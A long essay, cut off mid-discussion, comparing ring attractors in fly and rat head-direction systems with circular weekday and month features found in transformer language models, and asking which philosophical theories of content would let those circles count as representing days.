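# Ring attractors in brains, circular features in transformers, and what their differences mean for content

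## Rings in brains and circles in language models

Many animals keep an internal record of the direction they face. Neuroscientists have traced that record to groups of neurons whose joint activity runs round a ring. As the animal turns, the activity travels round the ring, and the ring is usually said to represent the animal's heading. In 2024 researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, reported something that looks similar in language models. A model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) for the seven weekday names lie in order round a circle, and so do those for the twelve months. Whether these circles represent days and months in the same sense depends on what justifies saying that the brain's ring represents heading.

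### The compass in the brain

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when the animal's head points in one particular direction. *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats* (Taube, Muller and Ranck, 1990) described such cells in detail. The rats chased food pellets inside a grey cylinder 76 cm across, with a white card on the wall as the only deliberate landmark. The researchers recorded single neurons through fine wires while a camera tracked two small lights on the rat's head. Of the 239 neurons they recorded in the postsubiculum, a region close to the hippocampus, 61 were head-direction cells.

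A tuning curve plots a neuron's activity against the value of some variable, here the direction of the head. Taube and colleagues' curves had a single peak, at 35 spikes a second on average, and fell linearly on either side. A typical cell fired over a range of about 90° and hardly at all outside it. The peaks of the 24 cells they analysed in most detail were spread evenly over the full 360°. If that holds for the whole population, roughly a quarter of the cells are active at any moment, and the direction of the head determines which quarter.

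Each cell also kept the same preferred direction wherever the rat stood. If a neuron responded to the sight of the white card, its preferred direction would change with the rat's position. With the card on the east side of the cylinder, for example, a rat by the north wall has to turn southeast to face it, and a rat by the south wall has to turn northeast. The cells' preferred directions did not converge on the card or any other point, which is good evidence that the cells track direction and not an object.

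If we arrange the cells in a circle by preferred direction, so that 359° sits next to 0°, the active quarter forms a single patch, the bump, which moves around the ring as the animal turns. In the rat this ring is only an ordering that researchers impose, but in the fruit fly it is also anatomical. The fly's compass neurons extend into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and each neuron covers one wedge of it. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball. A vertical stripe on a surrounding screen moved as the fly turned, and a fluorescent marker showed which compass neurons were active. They saw one bump, about 82° wide, that rotated with the stripe.

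The word "ring" has another sense, which is the one that carries over to language models. The firing rates of a hundred neurons form a list of a hundred numbers, which is a point in a hundred-dimensional space. As the animal turns through a full circle, this point traces a closed loop, called a ring manifold, through the space of possible activity patterns. The loop alone shows little about the wiring. Any set of neurons with smooth tuning to heading will trace one, even if none of them are connected to each other, because a heading of 360° is the same as a heading of 0°.

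A ring attractor is a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back on each other) whose stable states form a closed ring, so it can hold any angle without input. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fly circuit has both the connections and the dynamics of such a network, though with far fewer neurons than theorists had thought necessary. The evidence in mammals is less complete. The firing of head-direction cells fits the theory, but researchers had not yet measured the pattern of connections between them.

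Grid cells represent place rather than direction. Each one fires at locations that form a regular triangular lattice across the ground the animal covers. Cells within a module have lattices with the same spacing, so a rat that walks one lattice step returns the whole module to its starting state. This happens along two independent directions, so the module's states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded up to 2,571 neurons at once in rats and found this shape in the joint activity of all six modules they examined while the animals foraged. Five of the six modules still showed it during REM sleep, when the rats were not moving through their environment.

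### The circle in the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on text that a separate program has already cut into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own whole number. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention computes, for every token, how much weight to give to each earlier token, and brings over information from their vectors in those proportions. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds to it, so that if x is a token's vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving is

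x + a + m

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward network. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, a notion that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced. Early layers can write information into a few dimensions of the stream and later layers can read it out, as *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found in two language models. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

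In one pass, a transformer runs its layers once, in order, and no layer feeds back into itself or an earlier one. To write a longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the end and makes another pass. The fly's compass neurons, by contrast, act on one another continuously.

Researchers describe what the residual stream carries in terms of features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. Its hypothesis is that a token's vector is the sum of many such features, each in its own small subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly at right angles to each other. The simplest features have one dimension, such as a quantity that grows with the value of a number token.

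The weekday feature needs two dimensions. If the days are spaced evenly around a circle, each one seventh of a turn (about 51°) after the last, Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. On a straight line, Monday and Sunday would be the two days furthest apart. Engels and colleagues also required that a two-dimensional feature not be two simpler features side by side. Latitude and longitude might fail that test because they can vary independently, whereas each coordinate of a point on a circle limits the other to at most two values.

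To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for circles and other known shapes in the results. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a later and larger open model, the days and months also lay in order around circles.

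These circles are one type of feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a model arranges the values of one variable. In a circular feature, the curve closes on itself.

The resemblance to the brain extends beyond the circular shape. On an ideal weekday circle of radius 1, the days' positions along the direction from the centre to Wednesday are 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday. These values form a tuning curve that has one peak and falls smoothly on either side, much like that of a head-direction cell, except that a firing rate cannot go below zero and a week has only seven points at which to measure the curve.

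### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a walker's map, the vehicle is a thin line of blue ink and the content is a river. The content need not share the vehicle's properties, since the river is neither dry nor a few centimetres long. A phone can represent the same river with lit pixels, and the same blue line could stand for a motorway on a map with a different key. Content also makes error possible. If the river has changed course since the survey, the map is wrong even though the ink hasn't changed. A spill of blue ink that happens to match the river's shape cannot be wrong, because it has no content.

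In the fly, the vehicle is the bump and, on the usual account, the content is the heading. Two of Seelig and Jayaraman's results show why this distinction is useful. First, the angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly, and occasionally changed between trials in the same fly. A bump in a given wedge can therefore correspond to different headings in different flies, so the wedge alone doesn't determine the heading. Second, when they replaced the single stripe with a scene that had several features, the activity remained a single bump, 85° wide on average against 82° before, and continued to track the fly's orientation. If the ellipsoid body held a picture of the scene, the activity should have become broader and more complicated. So the best candidate for the content is the fly's orientation in its surroundings, not how those surroundings look.

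In a language model, the vehicle is a point on a circle in the residual stream, but its content is less clear. The point could represent Wednesday itself, a day when people go to work and shops open. It could also represent the word "Wednesday", or only a place in a cycle of seven words. A circle with the names of the days in order is consistent with all three.

### The argument from the brain to the model

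Written out, the reasoning that leads from the fly to the language model has five steps.

1. A ring of activity in the brain of a fly or a rat represents the direction the animal faces.
2. That claim is justified because the brain's ring has a certain property, or a certain combination of properties.
3. A language model also contains a ring, on which its activations for the weekday names lie in order.
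4. The ring in the model has the justifying property too.
5. So the ring in the model represents the days of the week.

The argument from the two rings holds only if the features that justified saying the brain "represents" are also present in the model. This premise is easy to leave out, but a shared ring shape doesn't establish it. Many things have that shape, including a dinner plate and the loop traced by any group of neurons with smooth tuning to heading.

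It is a mistake to conclude that the model represents nothing because it lacks some feature of the brain that played no part in justifying the claim about the brain. The fly's ring is made of living cells, for example, but a paper map can represent a place without containing any. It is also a mistake to conclude that the model represents nothing because the analogy fails. A street map and a set of spoken directions can represent the same route and have almost nothing else in common. If the model lacks the property that justified the claim about the brain, the argument from the brain doesn't support the claim about weekdays, which then needs separate support.

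Researchers often compare models with brains more carefully than this argument does. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest comparison, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the length of a line of text. The study found features that are active only over a limited range of character counts, one of them from about 35 to 55. It likens these to place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. It likens other features, which respond when the end of the line is near, to boundary cells, which fire at set distances from a wall. In both the model and the brain, a family of units covers a continuous quantity, and each unit responds to part of its range.

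They call the parallels suggestive but say that "the analogies are not perfect", and they put the model's "sensory" input in quotation marks because it is a sequence of integers. Their evidence that the model uses its character count comes from changing the count inside the model and seeing the line breaks change, not from the comparison with brains. Their curve is also open, twisting like a helix from low counts to high, so it is more like position along a running track than a compass heading. The analogy with head-direction cells therefore needs closed circles, such as the one for weekdays.

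Several properties of the brain's rings could justify the claim about heading. In their review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe the rodent and insect compasses as working in the same way, and they include three of these properties. First, landmarks correct the ring. This is a form of sensory coupling, in which a causal link from the world through the senses keeps the internal state matched to what it tracks. Second, an attractor holds the heading steady. In the fly, the bump sometimes kept its place for more than 30 seconds while the animal stood still in the dark. Third, signals from the animal's own movement update the ring, which makes path integration possible, meaning that the animal can estimate its direction or position by adding up its own movements. Evolved function is a fourth candidate. Flies presumably have this circuit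 because it helped their ancestors find their way, and something with a function can perform it badly, which makes sense of the idea of a mistake.

Most transformers seem to lack all four, at least in the form that brains have them. A text-bound model, one whose inputs, outputs and training data are text only, has no senses with which it could perceive a Wednesday. Its layers run once per pass, it does not walk or turn, and it came from training on text, not from natural selection.

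Downstream use is a fifth candidate, and the one for which transformers have the most promising evidence. A state that the rest of the system never uses doesn't function as a compass, however well it matches the world. Seelig and Jayaraman suggest that several functions of the surrounding brain region, including directed walking and place learning, may rely on the fly's ring. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, use their circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another.

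## What theories of content require of a ring

To argue from the brain's ring to the model's ring, we need to say which property justifies saying that the brain's ring "represents". Philosophers disagree about which property that is because they have several accounts of what gives a physical state its content. Each account would have us look for something different in a ring.

### Three claims in one sentence

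"The ring represents the animal's heading" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others open.

The vehicle claim is that certain activity forms a single vehicle, meaning one state that carries content. The fly's compass neurons could carry dozens of unrelated signals, but the single bump suggests that their joint activity forms one state. In the language model, the requirement that the weekday feature not split into two simpler ones likewise supports treating it as a single vehicle.

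The status claim is that this vehicle is a representation, not just a detector or relay. When a visitor presses a doorbell, a current flows and rings the bell. The current reliably accompanies visitors and has a useful effect, but we can explain all of this without saying that it represents a visitor. Justifying the status claim means meeting what the philosopher William Ramsey called the job description challenge. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, read this challenge as one that a state meets only if it can be right or wrong about something and affects behaviour because of that content.

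The content claim is that the vehicle represents one thing rather than another. Even if a bump represents something, that might be the fly's heading or the position of the stripe on the screen.

Even if researchers mapped every connection in the fly's compass and proved that it is a ring attractor, they would have established only the vehicle claim. They would still need an argument that the bump is about anything, let alone heading.

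### Reliable covariation

On the simplest account, the informational one, a state represents whatever it reliably covaries with. Head-direction cells fit it well, since an observer could work out the animal's heading from their firing rates. But the account doesn't require a ring, because a row of separate switches, each closing at a different heading, would satisfy it equally well.

Theories that explain content by covariation alone have difficulty accounting for error. Smoke covaries with fire and a tree's rings with its age, but neither can be mistaken. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* contrasts these examples with mental representations, which can be. The same problem arises for the fly on the floating ball. Its head was fixed in place, so its real heading never changed, yet the bump went round with the stripe. If covariation alone fixed content, the bump would have represented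 the stripe correctly and the fly would have made no mistake. But it is natural to say that the apparatus fooled the fly and that the bump represented turns the fly had not made.

### Function from history

Teleosemantic accounts appeal to the past to explain how a state can misrepresent. Roughly, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because tracking that thing helped states of its kind persist. The standard example is a frog that flicks its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in explaining that the habit has persisted because such things have usually been flies, or food. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and moving.

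On this account, the ring must have a history of natural selection or, as Shea allows, learning in which its effects helped. Its circular arrangement does not matter, since the row of switches could have the same function.

History may not determine a single content, however. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object that the frog's past explains why it targets certain things but doesn't settle whether its visual system represents them as black dots, flies or food. Egan thinks looking for the one correct candidate is largely pointless. The compass raises the same difficulty. Flies presumably benefited from states that tracked their heading, but the same states also tracked the flies' angle to whatever landmark was in view, and outside the laboratory the two usually changed together.

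### Why correspondences are cheap

A circle suggests a third account. The days lie on it in order, so it is tempting to think that the arrangement itself does the representing, as the arrangement of dots on a map does. Structural accounts develop this idea. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition of a structural correspondence. Take a set of vehicles v₁, v₂, … with a relation V among them, and a set of things h₁, h₂, … with a relation H among them. The two correspond if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every i and j,

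V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On an ideal weekday circle the vehicles are seven points. Let V hold when the second point lies a seventh of a turn clockwise from the first, and let H hold when the second day follows the first. The function that maps each day's point to that day satisfies the definition, and so does the function that maps each day's point to the next day. There are seven such functions, one for each rotation. If V and H hold between any two neighbours, there are fourteen, because reflections then preserve the relation too. The same points also correspond to the seven notes of a major scale, which starts again after the seventh, and to seven seats at a round table.

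A compass has infinitely many such mappings, because rotating the ring by any angle preserves the angles between its points. Structure alone therefore can't determine which position of the bump stands for north. Something else must link positions to headings, and that link can differ between flies. In the model, the token "Monday" produces the Monday point. This identifies one of the seven rotations but doesn't determine whether the point stands for the day or its name.

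The problem arises even without symmetry. Williams traces it back at least to the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. If you number any seven pebbles and collect the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (7, 1), the pebbles stand in a relation with exactly the same structure as the days of the week. So if you learn only that some relation on a set of things has a given structure, you learn almost nothing except how many things there are.

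Ruling out artificial relations like this one would not be enough, because natural relations are plentiful too. In an example of Shea's that Williams borrows, neurons differ slightly in hue, and under some mapping these differences mirror a relation among things in a person's surroundings. Few people would conclude that the hues represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to hue.

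### Exploitation and how to test for it

Structural accounts therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that using the correspondence explains its success at a task. Williams quotes a summary of three conditions these accounts share. First, the system undertakes some task, such as getting to a target location. Second, the outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task. Third, success depends on the degree of resemblance.

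The fly's compass would meet these conditions if the fly steered by it. If the ring were warped so that a 90° turn moved the bump by only 60°, the fly should steer off course. Its steering should get worse as the match between angles on the ring and angles in the world gets worse.

Williams breaks exploitation into two tests. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relations among the vehicles. The hue of neurons fails this test because later processing doesn't respond to it. A system can respond to each vehicle and still fail if it ignores the relations between them. For example, changing the Wednesday point might change a model's answer even if the distance from Wednesday to Friday had no effect.

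Some evidence that language models do respond to relations comes from experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Williams describes. They asked models for the capital of Poland and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activations, changing what would have been the output "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the models processed other prompts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" in the same way. The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only raised the right city in the model's ranking of possible next words. Still, the fact that one vector can turn many countries into their capitals suggests that the models respond to the relation between them. Williams adds that the models compute this vector by comparing France with Paris, but he calls this speculative.

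The second test, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. Distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances among its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

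For a language model, the hard part is saying what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which of these is its task.

Once we know the task, we can test rival correspondences against each other. Co-occurrence statistics, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other in text, don't always match the facts. For example, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". An experimenter could adjust a layer's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance on the task more.

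Chen, Gan and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They used two models' activations to estimate a named city's location, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct latitude and longitude. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the team scored the answers against the truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and that they tested no rival correspondence.

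The method is harder to apply to weekdays because it needs rival structures that differ. The days have exactly the same order as their names, so no adjustment could bring the circle closer to one and further from the other. Co-occurrence is an easier rival to test. If "Saturday" and "Sunday" appear together more often than "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", a circle based on co-occurrence would place the weekend days closer together, whereas the calendar spaces all the days evenly. A model that did better with an even circle would be using a regular cycle of seven, but we still couldn't tell whether it was a cycle of days or of names.

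### How much use is enough

"Exploit" has weaker and stronger readings. Artiga starts with a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. If the cell fires 50 times as fast when on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise, then a relation between the cell's states corresponds to a relation between sounds, and the cricket escapes bats because of the cell. Several critics concluded that plain detectors count as structural representations, which would make the status claim almost empty.

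Artiga answers that the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on but left each state matched to the right sound, the cricket would escape just as often. His test for real exploitation is to strengthen or weaken the correspondence between the relations and see whether success rises or falls with it.

By the same reasoning, a model could contain a circle without using its arrangement. Artiga suggests modelling a light-sensitive cell as a list that pairs each level of activity with a light intensity and an effect. The list leaves out the relations between levels, so we could change them freely and the cell would work as before. Similarly, to work out which day comes some number of steps after another, a model might store 49 answers, one for each combination of seven days and seven step sizes, and use the seven points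 on its weekday circle only as labels. If we scattered the points and updated the stored list to match, every answer would stay correct. The model exploits the circle only if it computes with the arrangement, for example by moving a fixed distance round it for each step.

Artiga then adds conditions one at a time. First he requires a component that responds to the relation itself. Some neurons may do this by detecting that two others fire in synchrony, which could indicate that a colour and a shape belong to the same object. Next he requires several mathematical operations on the vehicles. An insect probably meets this condition if it compares a remembered view of a feeding place with its present view and moves to reduce the difference. Path integration is another example. The strictest definition also requires that the representation be used while its object is absent, as when a rat's place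 cells fire in the order of a route before the rat sets off.

Artiga doubts that any of this vindicates resemblance itself, since even the cricket's cell relies on a correspondence in some loose sense. If the rat's map seems a much clearer case of representation, the added conditions may be the reason. Those conditions can easily occur separately. For example, a body clock can keep time for days without outside input and yet be a simple detector. If Artiga is right, the fact that weekdays form a circle matters much less than what the model does with that circle.

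Facchin is more sceptical still in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. He adopts four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski: the vehicle structurally resembles its target, the resemblance guides action, it can do so while the vehicle is cut off from the target, and the system can detect its errors. Facchin argues that no neural activity, at any scale, meets all four. One of his cases is the map of the body in the brain's touch region, where neighbouring neurons serve neighbouring body parts. He cites an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to this region in rats. Some connections preserved the map's layout and others scrambled it. All the rats learned to discriminate infrared lights, though those with scrambled connections took longer.

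As Facchin acknowledges, the experiment changed the neurons' inputs along with the layout, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layout. But we would expect a similar result from the fly's compass, which would presumably still work if we moved its neurons and kept all their connections and signals the same.

Facchin also objects that neurons respond to many things at once. Place cells respond to smells and the timing of events as well as to places, so the parts of the supposed map don't match parts of the world one to one. An obvious reply for a compass is to treat positions of the bump, rather than single neurons, as the parts. Each position can match one heading even though every neuron is active over a range of headings. Facchin would presumably reject this reply, since he extends his verdict to whole activation spaces, but the mixed responses of single neurons don't refute it.

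Facchin was one of the critics who counted some detectors as structural representations, but he has changed his mind. He now argues that a detector's states must follow one another with the same timing as the events they indicate, and that using the detector when those events are absent breaks this match in timing without harming the animal. So the resemblance can't be what guides the animal in those cases. A ring seems to escape this argument, because the angles between its positions stay the same whether or not anything outside is moving the bump.

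### Whether exploitation brings content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that a resemblance between internal states and the world can help to explain success, but they deny that it gives the states content. We can work out the Moon's position from the tides, and our conclusion may be true or false, but the tide is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Responding to failure doesn't require content either. They imagine a system that tries one key after another in a lock and treats resistance as a signal to change keys, which lets it correct mismatches without representing them.

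Segundo-Ortin and Hutto raise a similar doubt about place cells. Johnson and Redish found that when rats paused at a choice point, cells for the routes on either side fired in turn. Pfeiffer and Foster found firing that predicted the journey a rat was about to make. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that planning would need some part of the brain to evaluate these sequences and choose between them, and that the experiments hadn't shown whether or where this happens.

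Defenders of structural accounts can answer that "accurate" and "inaccurate" describe a real pattern, in which the animal succeeds when the state matches its target and fails when it doesn't. We call a street map accurate for much the same reason. A critic who accepts the pattern but reserves "content" for something richer seems to be disagreeing mostly about a word. The key is also a poor analogy for the fly's compass, because a key works only by touching the lock, whereas the fly's bump can keep its position after the landmark has gone.

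### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees that correspondences are easy to find and that use is crucial, but she rejects the idea that some natural relation fixes content. She distinguishes two kinds of content, one of which, mathematical content, comes from the function a mechanism computes. On one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find the course by the same subtraction.

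Cognitive content is the interpretation a theorist adds to show how the mathematics explains a particular ability, for example that some numbers stand for the hand and others for the target. Egan calls this an "intentional gloss". It depends partly on the theorist's interests and audience, and Egan holds that the same mechanism could have had a different gloss, or none, in another setting.

Extended to rings, Egan's view gives the fly's compass an angle as its mathematical content and heading as its gloss, because we want to explain how flies keep their bearings. The weekday circle would have a position in a cycle of seven as its mathematical content, and "day of the week" would be a reasonable gloss if we want to explain how the model answers questions about days. The claim about weekdays then means that talk of days helps explain what the model does. It doesn't imply that a natural relation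 ties the circle to days, so it is weaker and easier to defend. Egan still holds that neither a causal link nor a correspondence justifies the gloss unless the system uses the structure in a way that helps with the task.

### The removal test

We can test whether a property of the compass supports the claim about its content by imagining the compass without that property and asking whether the claim would still be justified. This "removal test" doesn't come from any of the philosophers above.

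The fly's compass neurons form a physical ring and the rat's head-direction cells don't, yet researchers say that both represent heading. The claim can't depend on a physical ring, so the lack of one in a transformer is no objection to saying that its circular features represent something.

If every connection leading out of the fly's compass were cut and the bump kept tracking the fly's heading, the bump would still represent heading on accounts where covariation is enough for content, but not on accounts where content requires downstream use. The removal test can't determine which account is right.

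The claim may also survive the loss of either of two properties but not the loss of both, in which case testing them one at a time would make each look unnecessary. Some properties are hard to remove alone. Without attractor dynamics, for example, the bump might fade in the dark, and the fly would then lose the bump's guidance as well as the attractor mechanism. Finally, the test concerns only the brain, so it can't show that a transformer's circle lacks content.

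Artiga's five definitions, the four conditions that Facchin adopts, Williams's two tests and Egan's view do not include attractor dynamics as a condition on content. The closest requirement is that a representation work when its object is absent, and an attractor is only one way to meet it. For example, a traveller in Buenos Aires can plan a trip with a paper map of Tokyo, which has no dynamics.

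In the table, "necessary" means that the account in its basic form requires the property. "Helpful" means that the property counts in favour but isn't required, and "irrelevant" means that it has no role of its own.

| Property | Informational | Structural | Teleosemantic | Egan's gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order round a circle | Irrelevant | Necessary, if the target is a cycle | Irrelevant | Helpful |
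| Attractor dynamics | Irrelevant | Helpful, for use when the object is absent | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Path integration | Irrelevant | Helpful, as a rich use of the structure | Irrelevant | Helpful, as the function computed |
| Sensory coupling | Necessary, in causal versions | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Evolved function | Irrelevant | Helpful, for settling the task | Necessary, unless learning supplies the function | Irrelevant |
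| Downstream use | Irrelevant | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |

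## What the ring is connected to

Researchers named head-direction cells before anyone modelled them as a ring attractor. James Ranck reported the first such cells in 1984, Taube and colleagues measured them in detail in 1990, and attractor models followed in 1995 and 1996. According to Chen and colleagues, theorists originally developed networks of this type to explain head-direction coding and path integration. The models started from the cells' tuning to heading, so attractor dynamics can't have been the original reason for connecting the cells with heading.

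Taube and colleagues classed cells as head-direction cells because the cells' firing correlated with something outside the brain, the direction of the rat's head in the horizontal plane. They presented their work as a study of "behavioral and spatial firing correlates". Because the rats moved freely, the recordings could separate the effect of direction from the effects of place and behaviour. The recordings couldn't show how the cells connect with one another or what the rest of the brain does with their firing.

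### How signals reach the ring

Landmarks fix which heading goes with which position on the ring. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, reported how the cells' firing changed when they altered the rats' surroundings. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers* describes a later experiment with 30 head-direction cells in five rats. When the experimenters turned a cue card by 90°, the cells' preferred directions usually turned by a corresponding amount. Bechtel (2014), in *Investigating neural representations*, notes that when experimenters removed the visual cues, the preferred directions of head-direction cells and the firing locations of place cells often rotated by an unpredictable angle, but they rotated together.

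In rats, vision reaches the head-direction system through the cortex. The postsubiculum and the retrosplenial cortex both connect with the primary visual areas, and both contain head-direction cells. Lozano, Page and colleagues (2017), in *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination*, recorded from both regions while rats explored an arena where they had to tell two opposing landmarks apart to orient themselves. They found no difference in how the regions handled the landmarks, but the signal from the retrosplenial cells was about 48 milliseconds ahead of the head's actual direction. A cell that responded only to vision would lag behind, so these cells presumably also use signals about the turn itself.

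Such signals can come from the rotation-sensing vestibular organs of the inner ear, or from copies of the brain's commands to the muscles. Chen and colleagues describe the rodent network as tightly coupled to a pathway that carries vestibular signals through the mammillary nuclei, a pair of small structures at the base of the brain. Stackman and Taube (1998), in *Firing Properties of Rat Lateral Mammillary Single Units*, recorded from part of this pathway, which is connected with the postsubiculum. Most of the cells there responded to the head's direction, its pitch or its speed of turning, so this is a plausible place for information about turning to update the direction signal.

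The fly has comparable inputs, and researchers know their wiring in more detail. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (Stentiford, Knight and colleagues, 2024) describes the visual route from the optic lobe through two relay stations to cells called ring neurons. These cells inhibit the compass neurons. Other ring neurons bring in information about wind, polarised light and temperature. Signals about turning arrive through separate cells that push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise. If the fly has only these turning signals, errors accumulate.

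Each visual ring neuron contacts every compass neuron, so the anatomy alone doesn't tie a particular view to a particular bump position. One proposal is that the fly learns the match. When a view and a bump position occur together, the synapses between the corresponding cells change, and the same view later brings the bump back to that position. Stentiford and colleagues built this rule into a simulation. After two full turns with both vision and turning signals, the simulated bump followed a third turn on vision alone. They then replaced the single bright bar with two identical bars on opposite sides and removed one after three more turns. The network either kept its original match or adopted a new one, depending on which bar remained. A learned match would also explain why the angle between bump and stripe differs from fly to fly.

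### What the claim about content does for research

Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss that a theorist adds to a mechanism. Bechtel argues that the history of place cells doesn't fit this picture, because neuroscientists used claims about what the cells represent to decide what to investigate next.

John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess lengthened the walls of a rat's enclosure and found that the area in which a place cell fired sometimes stretched and sometimes split in two. If place cells represent the rat's location, they must receive information about its distance from the walls. Modellers therefore proposed that some cells fire when a boundary is a set distance from the animal. In 2009 Lever and colleagues found such cells in the subiculum, next to the hippocampus.

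Ranck warned that a correlation might mislead, because a neuron's firing could reflect a drive such as hunger, the level of some substance in the blood, or an internal timing mechanism. He thought researchers had to learn what nearly all of a region's inputs and outputs correlate with, and then see how the region transforms the inputs into the outputs. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel addressed the output side by cutting the fornix, a major pathway into and out of the hippocampus, in rats. The rats could no longer learn to find water that stayed in the same place, though they did somewhat better when a light marked it.

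Egan could accept all of this history and reply that a gloss can be a good guide to research. A research programme's success doesn't show that content is a natural relation. But the claim about place was more than a label, because it implied that the cells should receive certain inputs, and researchers could have looked for those inputs and not found them.

### Removing the connection

Suppose a rat's head-direction cells formed a ring attractor with a single bump but had never received any signal from the eyes, the inner ear or the motor system. The bump would stay still or wander, with no dependable relation to the way the rat was facing, and researchers would have no reason to associate it with heading. Sensory coupling therefore, by the removal test, supports the claim about content. The 1990 evidence for that claim also depended on this coupling, because it was a correlation that nothing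 else could produce.

The bump still represents heading during a temporary loss of input. If a rat loses sight of its landmarks and the bump drifts by 30°, we say that the rat's estimate of its heading is wrong, which makes sense only if the bump still represents heading. The bump would stop representing heading only if it permanently lost both turning signals and vision. With turning signals alone, it would follow changes in heading for a while, and with vision alone it would follow the landmarks.

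The connection doesn't have to pass through a sense organ. If an engineer strapped an electronic compass to the rat and wired its output to the ring, the bump would track heading through the device, and there would be no obvious reason to stop calling it a representation of heading. In Seelig and Jayaraman's experiment, the link between the fly's turns and its internal compass ran through a computer-controlled screen. For the bump to represent heading, there must be some dependable link from heading to bump. That link must operate while the animal is moving about, because the bump is supposed to represent the animal's current heading.

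### What a text-bound model receives

A text-bound model receives only numbers that stand for tokens. Williams introduces the worry this raises with a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually answers in place of one speaker. Its replies seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't link the signal "coconut" to one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a language model trained only on text doesn't understand its text either.

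The model's current position on the weekday circle depends on the prompt. If a user writes on a Friday that today is Wednesday, the activation goes to the Wednesday point, so the circle doesn't track the current day the way the fly's bump tracks its current heading. But the usual claim is only that the circle represents the days of the week, as a printed calendar does without tracking today's date. To assess that claim, we mainly need to know what put the points in order.

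### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, answer this question for the months. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a large body of text, and let P(i, j) be the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If the words were scattered independently, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from independence by

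M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

This is 0 for independent words and about 0.67 for two words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict.

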